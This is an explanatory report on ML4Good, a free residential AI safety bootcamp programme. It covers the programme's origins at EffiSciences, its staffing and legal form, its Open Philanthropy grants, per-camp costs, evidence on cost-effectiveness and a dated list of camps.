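# ML4Good: Funding, Costs and Organisation

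## What is ML4Good, and who runs it?

ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", runs short residential courses for people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The name refers to both the courses, known as bootcamps or camps, and the organisation that runs them. The first camps took place in France in 2022. The camps are free to attend and now take place on several continents.

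A camp currently lasts eight days, though earlier ones mostly ran for ten. About 20 people live and study together throughout. ML4Good (2026) offered free tuition, accommodation and meals in its call for that summer's European camps. Participants paid for their own travel, with some help in cases of need. In its call for the spring camps, ML4Good (2026) asked for 10 to 20 hours of preparation.

ML4Good has two tracks, and the technical one is the original. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, of the French non-profit that started the camps, described it in mid-2023. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees stayed in a rented lodge in the countryside and at first spent about seven hours a day on technical sessions. Trainees started with the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and worked up to writing a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch.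 They also learned some reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, and some interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. They spent evenings on talks and a condensed reading course on AI safety, and the last days on papers and small projects. The camp was modelled on MLAB, a longer and more expensive technical bootcamp. Dana and colleagues made theirs shorter because they thought most of the benefit came from getting people started in the field and comparatively little from extra technical depth.

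The pace is hard. A participant in the March 2024 camp in Britain wrote in *Experience Report* that it was fun and valuable, but that they would have liked a slightly lighter schedule because the later sessions each day often became less productive. They advised others to keep a day or two free afterwards to recover.

The governance track is newer. ML4Good (2025) announced the first governance camp for 17 to 27 July 2025, open to people in Europe with no technical background. It replaces the coding with workshops on explaining AI risks, policy strategy, drafting standards and dealing with the media. It is not quite clear how much of the technical curriculum it keeps. ML4Good's *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, a role description from early 2025, describes a plan to keep about 60% and rewrite 40%. A few months later, Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time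 employees, told Gergő Gaspar, who works in marketing, that around 40% came from the technical curriculum. One of these accounts probably has the kept and rewritten shares reversed.

Oliveira also said that a regional camp typically drew 130 to 150 applications. Staff read them all without using AI, invited around 40 people to a 15-minute interview and accepted about 20. Staff had recently added the interview because language models had made it harder to judge motivation from a written form. They gave more weight to motivation and plans than to technical background. The camps had begun with students, but by 2025 ML4Good also wanted people with work experience, who are easier to place in jobs.

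Many applicants and most of the funders come from effective altruism, a movement and set of ideas about how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, using evidence and calculation where possible. Many of its members see risks from advanced AI as one of the most important problems to work on. They also tend to judge a programme by what would have happened without it, a habit that shaped ML4Good from the start.

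### From a French project to a separate organisation

The non-profit EffiSciences created the camps. It was founded in France in January 2022 to turn scientific research towards what it saw as the century's most pressing problems. By mid-2023, according to Dana and colleagues, it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Its AI safety unit's experiments included the camps, accredited university courses, one-day trainings, hackathons, talks and study groups. All of these were field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them rather than doing the research.

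The bootcamp outperformed the other formats EffiSciences tried. Of the 36 people who attended the first two French camps, Dana and colleagues counted 16 as highly involved in AI safety afterwards. Two hackathons had reached about 150 students and produced three such people, and the study groups mostly died out once they met remotely. To compare formats, EffiSciences estimated how much full-time work in AI safety each one would add that would not have happened otherwise. It credited the two camps with the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people, or 3.7 per camp. These are the organisers' own estimates, and the camps, unlike an open hackathon, selected for motivation, so part of the gap probably reflects who attended. Still, this result is the reason ML4Good exists separately today, and its later recruitment material cites EffiSciences' conclusion that the camps were the most effective of the many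 activities it tried.

Groups in other countries soon ran their own camps. A group in Lausanne that grew out of the first French camp held one in Switzerland in February 2023 and planned another for September. Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organised one in Germany. EffiSciences supplied teachers, programmes, exercise notebooks and logistical advice, and offered the same help to anyone who wanted to run a camp in their own country. ML4Good later said that it was then a network of camps "organised by proactive individuals", with no permanent staff.

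Oliveira told Gaspar that under this arrangement, organisers had handled one camp at a time and had probably spent more on each, because nobody had set up workflows that carried over to the next. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made its grant for two camps in Britain to another body, Dandelion Labs.

By February 2025 this had changed. ML4Good wrote in the role description that it had "recently set up an organisation" so that it could employ full-time staff and take longer-term funding. The grant records are consistent with this. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* lists ML4Good as the recipient of a January 2025 grant, and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a later two-year grant to ML4Good.

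### What kind of legal body it is

There is little evidence of ML4Good's legal form or where it is based. It called itself a "non-profit project" in its 2025 call for applicants, but that phrase doesn't specify a legal form. Its job advertisements and the two-year grant both give amounts in pounds, but this doesn't establish that it is based in the UK, because many organisations hire or receive money in foreign currencies.

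British company data has one likely match for ML4Good. CorpSignals, a commercial copy of the company register, lists *Ml4good Ltd* as a private company limited by guarantee, number 16065072, incorporated on 6 November 2024. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a fixed, usually token, sum if it closes with debts. British non-profits often choose this form, but they must meet separate conditions to be charities. CorpSignals files the company under education and gives it an address in Polegate, in the south of England, that 326 companies share.

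The name, line of business and date fit an organisation that was "recently" set up in February 2025. But the CorpSignals entry does not mention bootcamps, and ML4Good's job advertisements give no company number or registered address. The two are probably the same body, but confirming this would require a document that includes both the company number and the camps.

CorpSignals' entry, from around June 2026, lists no accounts. The first accounts were not due until August 2026, because a new private company in Britain generally has 21 months to file them.

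The entry also shows a single director and a single controlling person, both unnamed. Oliveira, however, described "our board" as eager to get people ready to contribute quickly. If Ml4good Ltd is ML4Good, either that board was advisory and had no legal powers, or its members served somewhere other than as the company's registered directors. Neither Oliveira nor the job advertisements named them.

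### EffiSciences, CeSIA and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie

In May 2024 EffiSciences set up a third organisation, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), in Paris. ML4Good says that EffiSciences' AI unit became CeSIA, so the team that invented the camps moved there, and the new ML4Good organisation took over the camps. Besides training, CeSIA works on policy, public awareness and technical projects.

ML4Good and CeSIA overlapped heavily at first. In its 2024 appeal on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, CeSIA listed "our ML4Good bootcamps" in its track record and bootcamps among its planned activities. Its head of operations, Florent Berthet, was also executive director of EffiSciences at the time. He told a would-be donor that EffiSciences was still CeSIA's legal structure and that CeSIA would later register as a separate non-profit. By early 2025, ML4Good was already distancing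 itself somewhat from CeSIA, which it listed alongside the European AI Office as a place where its alumni had found work.

The main remaining link between them is Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who coordinated most of EffiSciences' AI work, started the ML4Good camps, wrote the original curriculum and became CeSIA's executive director. In early 2025 he and Jonathan Claybrough were to supervise the new governance curriculum, and Oliveira expected Ségerie to teach at the first governance camp. In August 2025 ML4Good's *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025) still listed him as the curriculum's supervisor, so the head of CeSIA oversaw what ML4Good taught. The interview and the advertisements contain no information on whether he also sat on ML4Good's board or had any say over its budget.

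### Staff and decisions

According to Oliveira, the permanent team was two full-time people, herself and a colleague called Nia, presumably the Nia Gardner who had helped to start the German camp. Everyone else worked on contract.

Each camp had at least one lead teacher and two to four teaching assistants. Oliveira thought that two experienced assistants could manage 20 participants but that two new ones would struggle. Some camps also had a co-teacher, who was there partly to learn to lead a later camp. With more regions to cover, ML4Good needed more people who could run the teaching without help from France. In its 2024 call for partners and staff, ML4Good asked assistants for around 15 hours of preparation and about nine hours a day at the camp. Assistants taught some sessions, ran discussion groups and had a say in the curriculum. ML4Good accepted assistants with varied levels of experience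 because it considered assisting a good way to learn.

Writing ML4Good's first governance curriculum was a contract job of one or two days a week for three months, followed by full-time attendance at the camp as lead instructor. The camp was originally planned for June 2025 but took place in July.

Oliveira has since left. In August 2025 ML4Good advertised for a director or co-director, and the advertisement is the best public account of who decides what. The director was to handle:

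- hiring, accounts, the budget and fundraising;
- each camp from end to end, including outreach, applications and the teaching team, and on occasion the grocery shopping or a broken internet connection;
- strategic questions, such as which regions to prioritise and which kinds of participant;
- new programmes, partnerships and the evaluation of impact.

The director did not need deep knowledge of AI safety, because technical staff developed the content and Ségerie supervised it. The director only had to manage that work as a project. On paper, the central office controlled where camps happened and who attended, and Ségerie had the final say on what participants learned. The board's role is less clear. Oliveira linked the shift towards experienced professionals to the board's sense that powerful AI might arrive soon, which suggests that the board set priorities at least some of the time.

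The advertisement does not establish who leads ML4Good now. The two 2026 calls for participants do not name a director, and neither does the teacher application form (ML4Good, 2026), which gives a general contact address. The form was open in November for camps in early 2027. It shows that ML4Good still relies on a changing pool of teachers, with applications open all year round. ML4Good is also looking for people who could teach at a bootcamp for founders of organisations, and for people with expertise in biosecurity, so its subjects seem likely to expand beyond the two existing tracks.

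### What local partners do

In 2023 a local group ran its own camp with EffiSciences' help. By 2024 ML4Good largely ran the camps, with help from local partners. In its call that year, it asked partner organisations for someone to help with operations (especially finding a venue), do outreach in the country and attend the camp. It estimated that an individual organiser would work around 150 hours over four months, including the ten-day camp. It provided the curriculum, teachers and assistants, and the exact division of work was negotiable. By August 2025 ML4Good expected its own director to be responsible for the camps from start to finish.

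The first partner under this model was the Condor Initiative, for the July 2024 camp in Brazil, the first outside Europe. ML4Good credits that camp with creating or reviving four AI safety groups in Latin America, including one in Colombia. ML4Good then ran a camp in partnership with AI Safety Colombia. If that was the same group, a camp had produced the host of a later one, as had happened in Lausanne. *Spring '26 bootcamps* (2026) names AI Safety South Africa as a partner for South Africa in 2026, but that listing is machine-written and doesn't describe the partner's role.

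A different sort of partnership appeared in September 2026. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential seminar in East Sussex that ML4Good ran with the company EquiStamp. The 19 participants were senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions, most of them new to AI safety and effective altruism. A year earlier, Oliveira had said that one of ML4Good's main difficulties was that it wanted to reach people like these, outside its usual circles, but did not know where to find them.

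## Who has paid for the camps, and how much?

Almost all the money publicly linked to ML4Good came through Open Philanthropy, which recommended five grants totalling about $1.30 million for particular camps or for ML4Good itself. Nearly three quarters of that is one two-year grant from 2025. EffiSciences also received three grants totalling $224,600 for its work as a whole. Some of this probably helped pay for camps, but no breakdown has been published.

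### Grants for the camps and for ML4Good

The public records of these grants are only a few sentences long. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025) gives the sum, the month and the purpose, which was to support in-person bootcamps for early-career professionals. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany — ML4Good Bootcamp (2024)* is equally brief. The funder converted the amounts below to dollars.

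| Award date | Funder | Legal recipient | Amount | In dollars | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Germany | €37,098 | $40,377 | ML4Good camp in Germany |
| Before May 2024 (estimate) | Open Philanthropy | Dandelion Labs | £82,300 | $104,803 | Two camps run by ML4Good UK |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Germany | €53,000 | $57,000 | Ten-day ML4Good camp in Germany |
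| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | ML4Good | £114,504 | $140,382 | In-person AI safety bootcamps |
| Between January and August 2025 (estimate) | Open Philanthropy | ML4Good | £709,496 | $954,911 | In-person AI safety bootcamps, over two years |
| **Total** | | | | **$1,297,473** | |

The date of the Dandelion Labs grant is an estimate based on its wording. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "growing and empowering the community", an older name for the area of work it was calling "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" by May 2024, so the grant is probably earlier than that. The two camps it funded may well be the British ones of 2024. The first was in March, and ML4Good (2024) advertised the second for 31 August to 10 September.

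The two-year grant came after the January 2025 grant and was in Open Philanthropy's database by August 2025. The January grant works out at $1.23 to the pound and the two-year grant at $1.35, which suggests that the two-year grant was made in late spring or summer, because the pound did not reach that level until late spring.

Open Philanthropy later merged the two grants to ML4Good into a single database entry of £824,000 ($1,095,293), which is exactly their sum in both currencies. Counting this entry as a sixth grant would count the same money twice and raise the total to almost $2.4 million.

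### How the money reaches a camp

Open Philanthropy's staff assess proposals and recommend grants, but the money comes from donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists the two-year grant and the May 2024 grant for the German camp on its site. It probably funded the other three grants too.

Until 2025 the money went to host organisations, possibly because ML4Good did not yet exist as a legal entity and needed another body to accept the grants and hold the funds. Effective Altruism Germany did this for the German camps and Dandelion Labs for the British ones. The grant records do not show whether the hosts kept a share for administration or what happened to any money left over.

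ML4Good received its first direct grant in January 2025, two months after Ml4good Ltd was incorporated. The timing makes it a little more likely that the company and the bootcamp organisation are the same body, since a grantmaker generally needs a legal entity to pay.

### Why Open Philanthropy funds camps like these

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in an open call for proposals to build capacity for dealing with risks from AI. It thought AI might change civilisation in the coming decades at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. It did not know whether such a change would go well, but it thought that people working now could improve the odds. It therefore wanted to help more people enter the field, including people from outside computer science, and listed bootcamps as one way to do so.

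The call lists ML4Good, BlueDot and MATS as examples of training programmes that Open Philanthropy had already funded. BlueDot teaches online courses on AI safety and governance, and MATS runs research and seminar programmes in Berkeley. Individuals and organisations could apply at any time, and Open Philanthropy expected to decide most cases within eight weeks. UC Santa Cruz's notice to possible applicants, *Open call*, lists the same funding programme under the name Coefficient Giving, with no fixed award size.

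This is an argument for funding training in general, but it does not show that a camp of eight or ten days adds more people to the field than a longer fellowship or a cheaper online course would. The call contains no assessment of ML4Good's results, and the grant records contain no reasoning beyond each grant's purpose. The closest thing to public evidence is EffiSciences' own estimate for the first French camps.

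Open Philanthropy presumably saw more than this in the applications. It gave both Effective Altruism Germany and ML4Good a second, larger grant, so it was probably satisfied with what it saw.

Open Philanthropy said in the call that it had already funded a number of technical alignment programmes. It was keen to fund new ones, but thought that other subjects might be relatively neglected, such as compute governance (rules for the chips and data centres that AI depends on) and information security at AI companies. This is less encouraging for ML4Good, whose original track is in technical alignment. Its governance track is closer to those other subjects, though there is no evidence that ML4Good created it for this reason.

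### General grants to EffiSciences

EffiSciences received money for its wider work before any of the grants above. Open Philanthropy recommended $9,600 in January 2023, when it described EffiSciences as a university student group. A much larger grant followed that July, according to Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)*, part of a site that reproduces Open Philanthropy's grant records. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave another $10,000 through the Lightspeed Grants programme, according to a Survival and Flourishing Fund table (2023).

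| Award date | Funder | Legal recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Open Philanthropy | EffiSciences | $9,600 | Encouraging students to research existential risks |
| July 2023 | Open Philanthropy | EffiSciences | $205,000 | Encouraging students to research existential risks |
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | EffiSciences | $10,000 | General support |
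| **Total** | | | **$224,600** | |

Open Philanthropy's two grants covered AI alignment, biological risks and climate change, so ML4Good can have received only part of the money. EffiSciences also had other AI safety expenses, including educational hackathons. In *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet put the cost of the hackathons at about €12,000 and thought this too much for the results.

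Some of the general funding probably helped camps outside France. EffiSciences asked for support on Manifund partly to keep helping groups abroad launch bootcamps. By then it had helped with two in Switzerland and one in Germany. Its most recent funding had come from Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants. If EffiSciences was also paying staff to help with a German camp, a grant to the German host would have been only part of the camp's full cost.

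None of these grants explains who paid for the first French camps, which took place in 2022. The earliest dates from January 2023.

### A Swiss grant that may belong with the others

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended CHF 45,165 ($51,248) for that year's Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp. The description in Longterm Wiki's *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp — AI Safety Bootcamp* mentions deep learning courses, paper readings, discussions and lectures, but not ML4Good.

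The timing fits, since the Lausanne group was planning its second camp for September 2023 and EffiSciences later counted two Swiss camps. The programme also sounds similar, although its brief description would fit many AI safety courses. This was probably the ML4Good camp under another name, but without a document connecting the two, it is safer to leave it out of the total. Including it would bring the earmarked grants to about $1.35 million.

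### From single camps to two years

At first, organisers had to find money for one or two camps at a time, sometimes quite late. The 2023 German camp ran from 24 August to 3 September, and applications closed on 30 June (ML4Good, 2023). Open Philanthropy awarded the grant for it in June. Unless they had an informal promise or other money, the organisers were therefore recruiting for a free camp at around the time they learned it was funded. The next German camp needed a new grant in May 2024.

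The January 2025 grant supported ML4Good's bootcamps in general rather than in a particular country. The two-year grant that followed provided about £355,000 a year, roughly three times the January grant. This was enough for ML4Good to employ staff between camps and book several camps ahead, which a grant to a German or British host did not allow. This matches ML4Good's stated reasons for setting up an organisation.

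If the two years began in mid-2025, they will end around mid-2027 and cover the spring 2026 camps (which ML4Good advertised as "fully paid-for"), the four more it offered in Europe that summer, and the camps due in early 2027. Coefficient Giving made no known grant to ML4Good in 2026, and ML4Good may not have needed one.

Good Ventures' published description of the two-year grant is a single sentence, which gives its purpose as supporting early-career professionals who are developing skills in machine learning and AI alignment. Neither ML4Good's governance track nor its 2026 seminar for senior professionals fits that description well. The funder may well have approved the wider programme, or other money may have paid for some of it.

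### Other possible sources of money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn and a few other donors, has no entry for ML4Good in its list of recommendations from 2021 to 2026. It has supported other training programmes. It recommended $639,000 for MATS in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, and it has supported AI Safety Camp, another programme for newcomers, several times.

The fund has also recommended money for French organisations related to ML4Good. In 2024 it recommended $48,000 for CeSIA, with EffiSciences as the receiving charity. In 2026 it recommended $145,000 for CeSIA as a separate legal entity, and listed a further $53,000 alongside. Because CeSIA and ML4Good still overlapped in 2024, a little of the first sum may have gone to the camps, but there is no reason to count the 2026 money as ML4Good's.

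ML4Good may never have applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's method suggests another possible explanation. Its advisers, called recommenders, estimate how much good extra money would do for each applicant, and the system tends to favour any project that at least one of them is excited about. An organisation with most of its costs already covered would have a weak case for more money, even with an enthusiastic recommender.

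The fund's main list leaves out the first payments from Lightspeed Grants, including the $10,000 for EffiSciences. A separate 2023 table includes those payments, but it has no entry for ML4Good either.

A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small AI safety projects, is harder to rule out. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 327 grants in *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for the previous 16 months. They wrote that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked not to be reported publicly. The average of about $27,000 each would have paid for a good part of an early camp. The first French camps took place during this period, but this shows only that a grant could exist without a public record.

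EffiSciences, the parent organisation, received some personal donations as well as institutional grants. When it later sought money for a biosecurity bootcamp, which was separate from ML4Good, it could commit €5,000 from earlier fundraising that included such donations. No local partner is known to have contributed cash to an ML4Good camp.

### Dependence on one funder

Open Philanthropy recommended all of the earmarked money and $214,600 of the $224,600 in general grants. The German and British hosts received money from the same source, so the funding was less spread out than the variety of recipients makes it look. Unpublished income could change the proportions, but ML4Good would need about $1.3 million from elsewhere to bring Open Philanthropy's share of its earmarked funding down to half.

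Participants knew about the connection, and one mentioned in *Reflections on ML4Good* that recent camps had received money from Open Philanthropy. ML4Good has said little in public about relying on this funding. When Gaspar asked who supported the organisation and how long the funding would last, Oliveira answered with the average cost of a camp. She knew the yearly budget but was not sure she could share it. She also said she had "no complaints" about the availability of funds and that ML4Good used its money quickly.

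Spending money quickly makes sense for an organisation that wants to train people soon, but it suggests that reserves are small. Earlier, despite its $205,000 grant of July 2023, EffiSciences had expected its funds to run out at the end of April 2024 and sought up to another year's funding through Manifund.

ML4Good's position is more comfortable than that, because it has had two years of funding from a grantmaker that has repeatedly renewed its support and used it as an example to other applicants. The longer-term risk is that a change of priorities at Coefficient Giving would affect every camp at once.

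A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund might not bring in a new donor either. Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, joined Tallinn in 2026 in funding many of the Fund's recommendations, so some of the money could come from him. ML4Good probably has until about mid-2027 to secure a renewal or find the money elsewhere.

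## What does a camp cost, and what do participants pay?

An ML4Good camp costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of about 20 participants. Participants pay nothing for teaching, meals or accommodation. Carolina Oliveira gave Gaspar the €30,000 figure in 2025, along with a low and a high example. In 2023, Dana and colleagues put the cost of the French camps at about €900 per participant. No camp has a public itemised budget.

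| Camp | Total cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| French camps, as of 2023 | about €16,000 | 18 on average | about €900 |
| Average camp, as of 2025 | about €30,000 | about 20 | about €1,500 |
| Low example, eight days | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| High example | about €40,000 | 26 | about €1,540 |

The last column is the total cost divided by the number of participants, except in the first row. For that row, EffiSciences published the cost per head, and the total is that figure multiplied by the average attendance at its first two camps.

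The €40,000 camp cost barely more per person than the average camp. ML4Good had planned it for 30 people, which would have brought the cost to a little over €1,330 each. Most costs are fixed once the organisers have booked the venue and teachers, so each empty place raises the cost per participant.

The rise in cost since 2023 is harder to explain. The first French camps cost about €90 per participant per day. The €22,000 camp, which was cheap for a later camp, cost about €137, or about 50% more. Inflation would account for only a small part of that increase. A likelier reason is that ML4Good now pays for work that people used to do for little or no pay.

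### What the money goes on

According to Oliveira, the largest expense is staff, meaning the teacher, the teaching assistants and a cook who makes vegan meals. The second largest is the venue. She did not give an amount for either.

One advertisement gives a rough idea of the pay. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, whose job summaries are machine-written, listed £1,630 for teaching on a five-day ML4Good law programme in September 2026 and 15 hours of work before and after it, or £326 per day of the camp. At that rate, one teacher and three assistants would cost about £10,400 (around €12,000) for eight days, which is 40% of an average camp's budget. Assistants probably earn less, and the cook would be extra, but the estimate fits Oliveira's ranking.

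New courses also have a one-off cost. In early 2025 ML4Good offered £7,000 to £9,000 to whoever would write its first governance curriculum and lead the first camp. Later governance camps can reuse most of that work.

The cost of a camp changes with:

- **Country.** Oliveira said that renting space in the UK was very expensive and that costs in Brazil and Colombia were much lower. She expected a planned camp in Canada to cost more than average.
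- **Group size.** A larger group needs a bigger venue and more assistants.
- **Experience of the team.** New assistants and teachers in training mean more people to pay, house and feed.
- **Length.** Going from ten days to eight saves two days of food and lodging, but recruitment and preparation take just as long, so the saving is probably less than a fifth.

ML4Good may not always pay market rent. A participant wrote in *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report* that the September 2024 camp in Britain took place at CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool that houses people working on effective altruist projects. The amount CEEALAR charged is not public.

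### What the figures may leave out

Dana and colleagues did not say what their €900 covered. They mentioned that the camps took a great deal of work, and EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers at the time.

EffiSciences later organised a five-day biosecurity bootcamp on a €5,000 budget, which covered the participants' lodging, insurance and food, but not a cook. It sought up to €5,000 more. It could have paid the cooks, organisers and teachers only if it had raised the full amount, and it said that this pay would still be well below the market rate. If the first ML4Good camps ran on similar terms, as seems likely, the €900 was mostly for food and lodging, but no document confirms this.

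An organiser and three assistants together put about 465 hours into a ten-day camp, based on estimates in ML4Good's 2024 call for partners and staff. This total excludes the hours of the lead teacher and the cook. The call described the experience people would gain but gave no rate of pay.

Oliveira did not say whether the €30,000 average included any of the permanent staff's pay. If, for illustration, two full-time employees together cost €100,000 a year, they would add about €8,300 to each of 12 camps, or a little over €400 per participant. Participants pay for most of their own travel, which is an additional cost.

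### Why the grants were larger than the budgets

The grants for individual camps were all larger than Oliveira's average. The German camps received €37,098 in 2023 and, according to Good Ventures, €53,000 in 2024. Open Philanthropy's grant for two British camps was £41,150 (about €48,000) per camp. With 20 participants per camp, these grants were between €1,850 and €2,650 per participant.

There are several possible reasons, all unproven:

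- Germany and Britain are expensive, while the €30,000 average probably includes cheaper camps in Latin America.
- The grants may have paid for local organisers, travel support or the host's administration, which a camp budget might leave out.
- Setting up each camp more or less from scratch may have cost more, as Oliveira suspected.
- The applicants may have asked for a safety margin and not spent all of it.

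The different lengths of older and newer camps may also matter, but both German camps ran for ten days, so length can't explain why the second grant was 43% larger than the first.

A grant may not have been a camp's only income either. ML4Good wrote in early 2025 that it had run bootcamps with money from Erasmus+, the European Union's programme for education and training, but did not say which camps or how much money. If any of the German camps received some of it, the gap between the grants and Oliveira's average would be even harder to explain.

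### The yearly budget

Oliveira hinted at the yearly budget by telling Gaspar that ML4Good was running 12 camps that year. At €30,000 each, they would cost €360,000.

This is not the total budget. It may leave out the two permanent employees, outreach, new curricula and reading well over 1,500 applications a year. The average is also based on past camps, and the 12 in 2025 may have had a different mix of countries.

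As a rough check, the two-year grant that Good Ventures lists comes to about £355,000 (€415,000) a year. After 12 camps at the average of €30,000, about €55,000 would remain, which is not much for two full-time salaries and everything else. Either the €30,000 already includes some central costs, or ML4Good had other money. Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant would have helped in the first year. A total of between €400,000 and €550,000 for 2025 would fit these figures, but this is a guess.

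### What participants pay

Participants in ML4Good camps pay only for their travel, and these terms have barely changed. The September 2024 camp in Britain was free, including room and board. ML4Good charged no fee for the April 2025 camp in Colombia and let people apply for travel support if they couldn't otherwise afford the fare. The first governance camp was also free, according to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, as were the spring 2026 camps.

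The same applies to the four European camps between 2 September and 27 October 2026, which ML4Good (2026) advertised as its summer camps. However, help with fares was available only for travel within the camp's region, and the application form asked people to choose a camp in their own part of the world, partly to reduce travel.

In 2025 ML4Good capped travel support at €180 per participant. Even if all 20 people at a camp had claimed the full amount, travel support would have cost €3,600, or 12% of an average budget. The full €180 would cover many train journeys and cheap flights within Europe, but fewer trips in Latin America, where distances are longer.

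For many participants, the time a camp takes is probably a bigger burden than the money. The autumn 2026 camps each took five to seven working days, plus any preparation. People with jobs may have to use annual leave, and Oliveira noted that students sometimes can't take the time off.

It is unclear whether participants paid a fee for the September 2026 seminar on frontier AI and law. In *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, the head of legal at ML4Good's partner EquiStamp asked readers to pass the invitation on to suitable lawyers and compliance staff, but did not mention a price. ML4Good does not usually charge participants, which suggests that the seminar was free. But its participants were senior professionals, whose employers often pay for training, so a fee would have been more realistic than at an ordinary camp.

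### Are the camps cost-effective?

The claim that the camps are good value comes from EffiSciences' results for the first two camps in France, which were 16 highly involved people and 7.4 counterfactual full-time equivalents. The two camps cost €32,400, or €900 for each of the 36 participants. That is about €2,000 per highly involved person and €4,400 per counterfactual full-time equivalent.

By the first of these measures, the camps cost half as much as EffiSciences' educational hackathons, which cost about €4,000 per highly involved person. The comparison is a little unfair because the hackathons were among EffiSciences' first big events, and Dana and colleagues thought they could have run them far better.

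A full-time equivalent here is a forecast of how much time participants would spend on AI safety "in the coming months", so it represents much less than a career. That time could include studying, writing blog posts, helping to teach a course, internships and policy work. If the forecast covered six months, a full year of such work would cost €8,800. If many participants stayed in the field for a decade, each year of work would cost very little, but the figures date from mid-2023, when it was too early to know whether they would.

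The cost figures are probably too low as well. EffiSciences kept the camp short partly because it preferred to run study groups and hackathons afterwards, so those activities account for some of the results and some of the expense. Later camps also cost more. If a €30,000 camp did as well as the first two, each full-time equivalent would cost about €8,100. With the €53,000 German grant, each would cost about €14,300.

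Even €14,300 would be cheap compared with a researcher's annual salary. The case for the camps therefore depends less on their price than on whether the 7.4 figure is roughly right, and there are two good reasons to doubt it.

EffiSciences had no comparison group. Dana and colleagues advised other organisers to concentrate on a very small number of people, who tend to stand out beforehand as exceptionally bright or motivated. These people are also the most likely to enter AI safety without a camp. EffiSciences tried to allow for this by counting only the work it thought it had caused, which was a matter of judgement.

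The other is a shortage of places at later stages. Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into research as clogged, and many of their trainees could not find a first internship. If the number of places is fixed, a trainee who gets one may take it from someone else, in which case the field might gain a better researcher but not an additional one.

The organisers' reasoning is still plausible. They think getting people started partly means making them realise that they could be doing meaningful work within two years, which doesn't require months of teaching. They also pointed out that their totals would have been higher if they had included the camps they helped to start abroad.

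There is little later evidence. By early 2025 ML4Good had run 11 camps, for perhaps 200 people. It has named employers of its alumni, including the European AI Office, SaferAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, but hasn't said how many alumni work at each or how many left the field. Participants rate the camps above 9 out of 10, and EffiSciences reported that their self-rated understanding rose from 2.76 to 3.47, without giving the scale. These results suggest the course is well run, but they are little evidence of its effect on careers. EffiSciences also wrote, in a fundraising appeal, that Open Philanthropy had found the camps cost-effective enough to increase their funding for 2025, but Open Philanthropy's brief grant records don't confirm the reason.

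The problem is common in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* describes an audit of 17 programmes, none of which had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking their participants.

ML4Good is well placed to do better. It already requires participants to agree to surveys after the camp, and it interviews about 40 people for every 20 it accepts. The 20 it turns down have passed the first round, so they are a reasonable, if imperfect, comparison group. Twelve camps a year would give a group of about 240, and asking them a year later what they were working on would cost very little.

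## How has money shaped the number and location of camps?

Money has affected the number of ML4Good camps more than their location. ML4Good ran at least four camps in 2024. In 2025, with permanent staff and larger grants, it planned 12. Funding caused some of this growth, but several of the first camps in new countries had no known grant, and the programme does not seem to have grown again after the two-year grant of 2025.

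### Camps by date and country

In the table below, "held" means that a participant, an organiser or EffiSciences later said the camp happened. "Announced" means only that ML4Good published the plan and invited applications. Some camps have both kinds of evidence. For example, ML4Good advertised the 2024 German camp for 23 September to 3 October, and someone who attended it wrote *Reflections on ML4Good*.

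| Date | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France (first two camps) | Held |
| February 2023 | Switzerland | Held |
| 24 August to 3 September 2023 | Germany | Held |
| September 2023 | Switzerland | Held |
| March 2024 | UK | Held |
| July 2024 | Brazil | Held |
| 31 August to 10 September 2024 | UK | Held |
| 23 September to 3 October 2024 | Germany | Held |
| 11 to 21 April 2025 | Colombia | Announced |
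| 16 to 26 May 2025 | Western Europe | Announced |
| 6 to 16 June 2025 | Central Europe | Announced |
| 17 to 27 July 2025 | France (governance) | Announced |
| 20 to 28 September 2025 | Singapore | Held |
| 11 to 19 April 2026 | Western Europe | Announced |
| 17 to 25 April 2026 | South Africa (technical) | Announced |
| 17 to 25 April 2026 | South Africa (governance) | Announced |
| 4 to 12 May 2026 | Europe (governance) | Held, in Lyon |
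| 6 to 14 May 2026 | Central Europe | Announced |
| 1 to 9 June 2026 | Canada | Announced |
| 2 to 10 September 2026 | UK | Announced |
| September 2026 | UK (law seminar) | Held |
| 14 to 22 September 2026 | France (governance) | Announced |
| 26 September to 4 October 2026 | France (technical) | Announced |
| 19 to 27 October 2026 | France (governance) | Announced |

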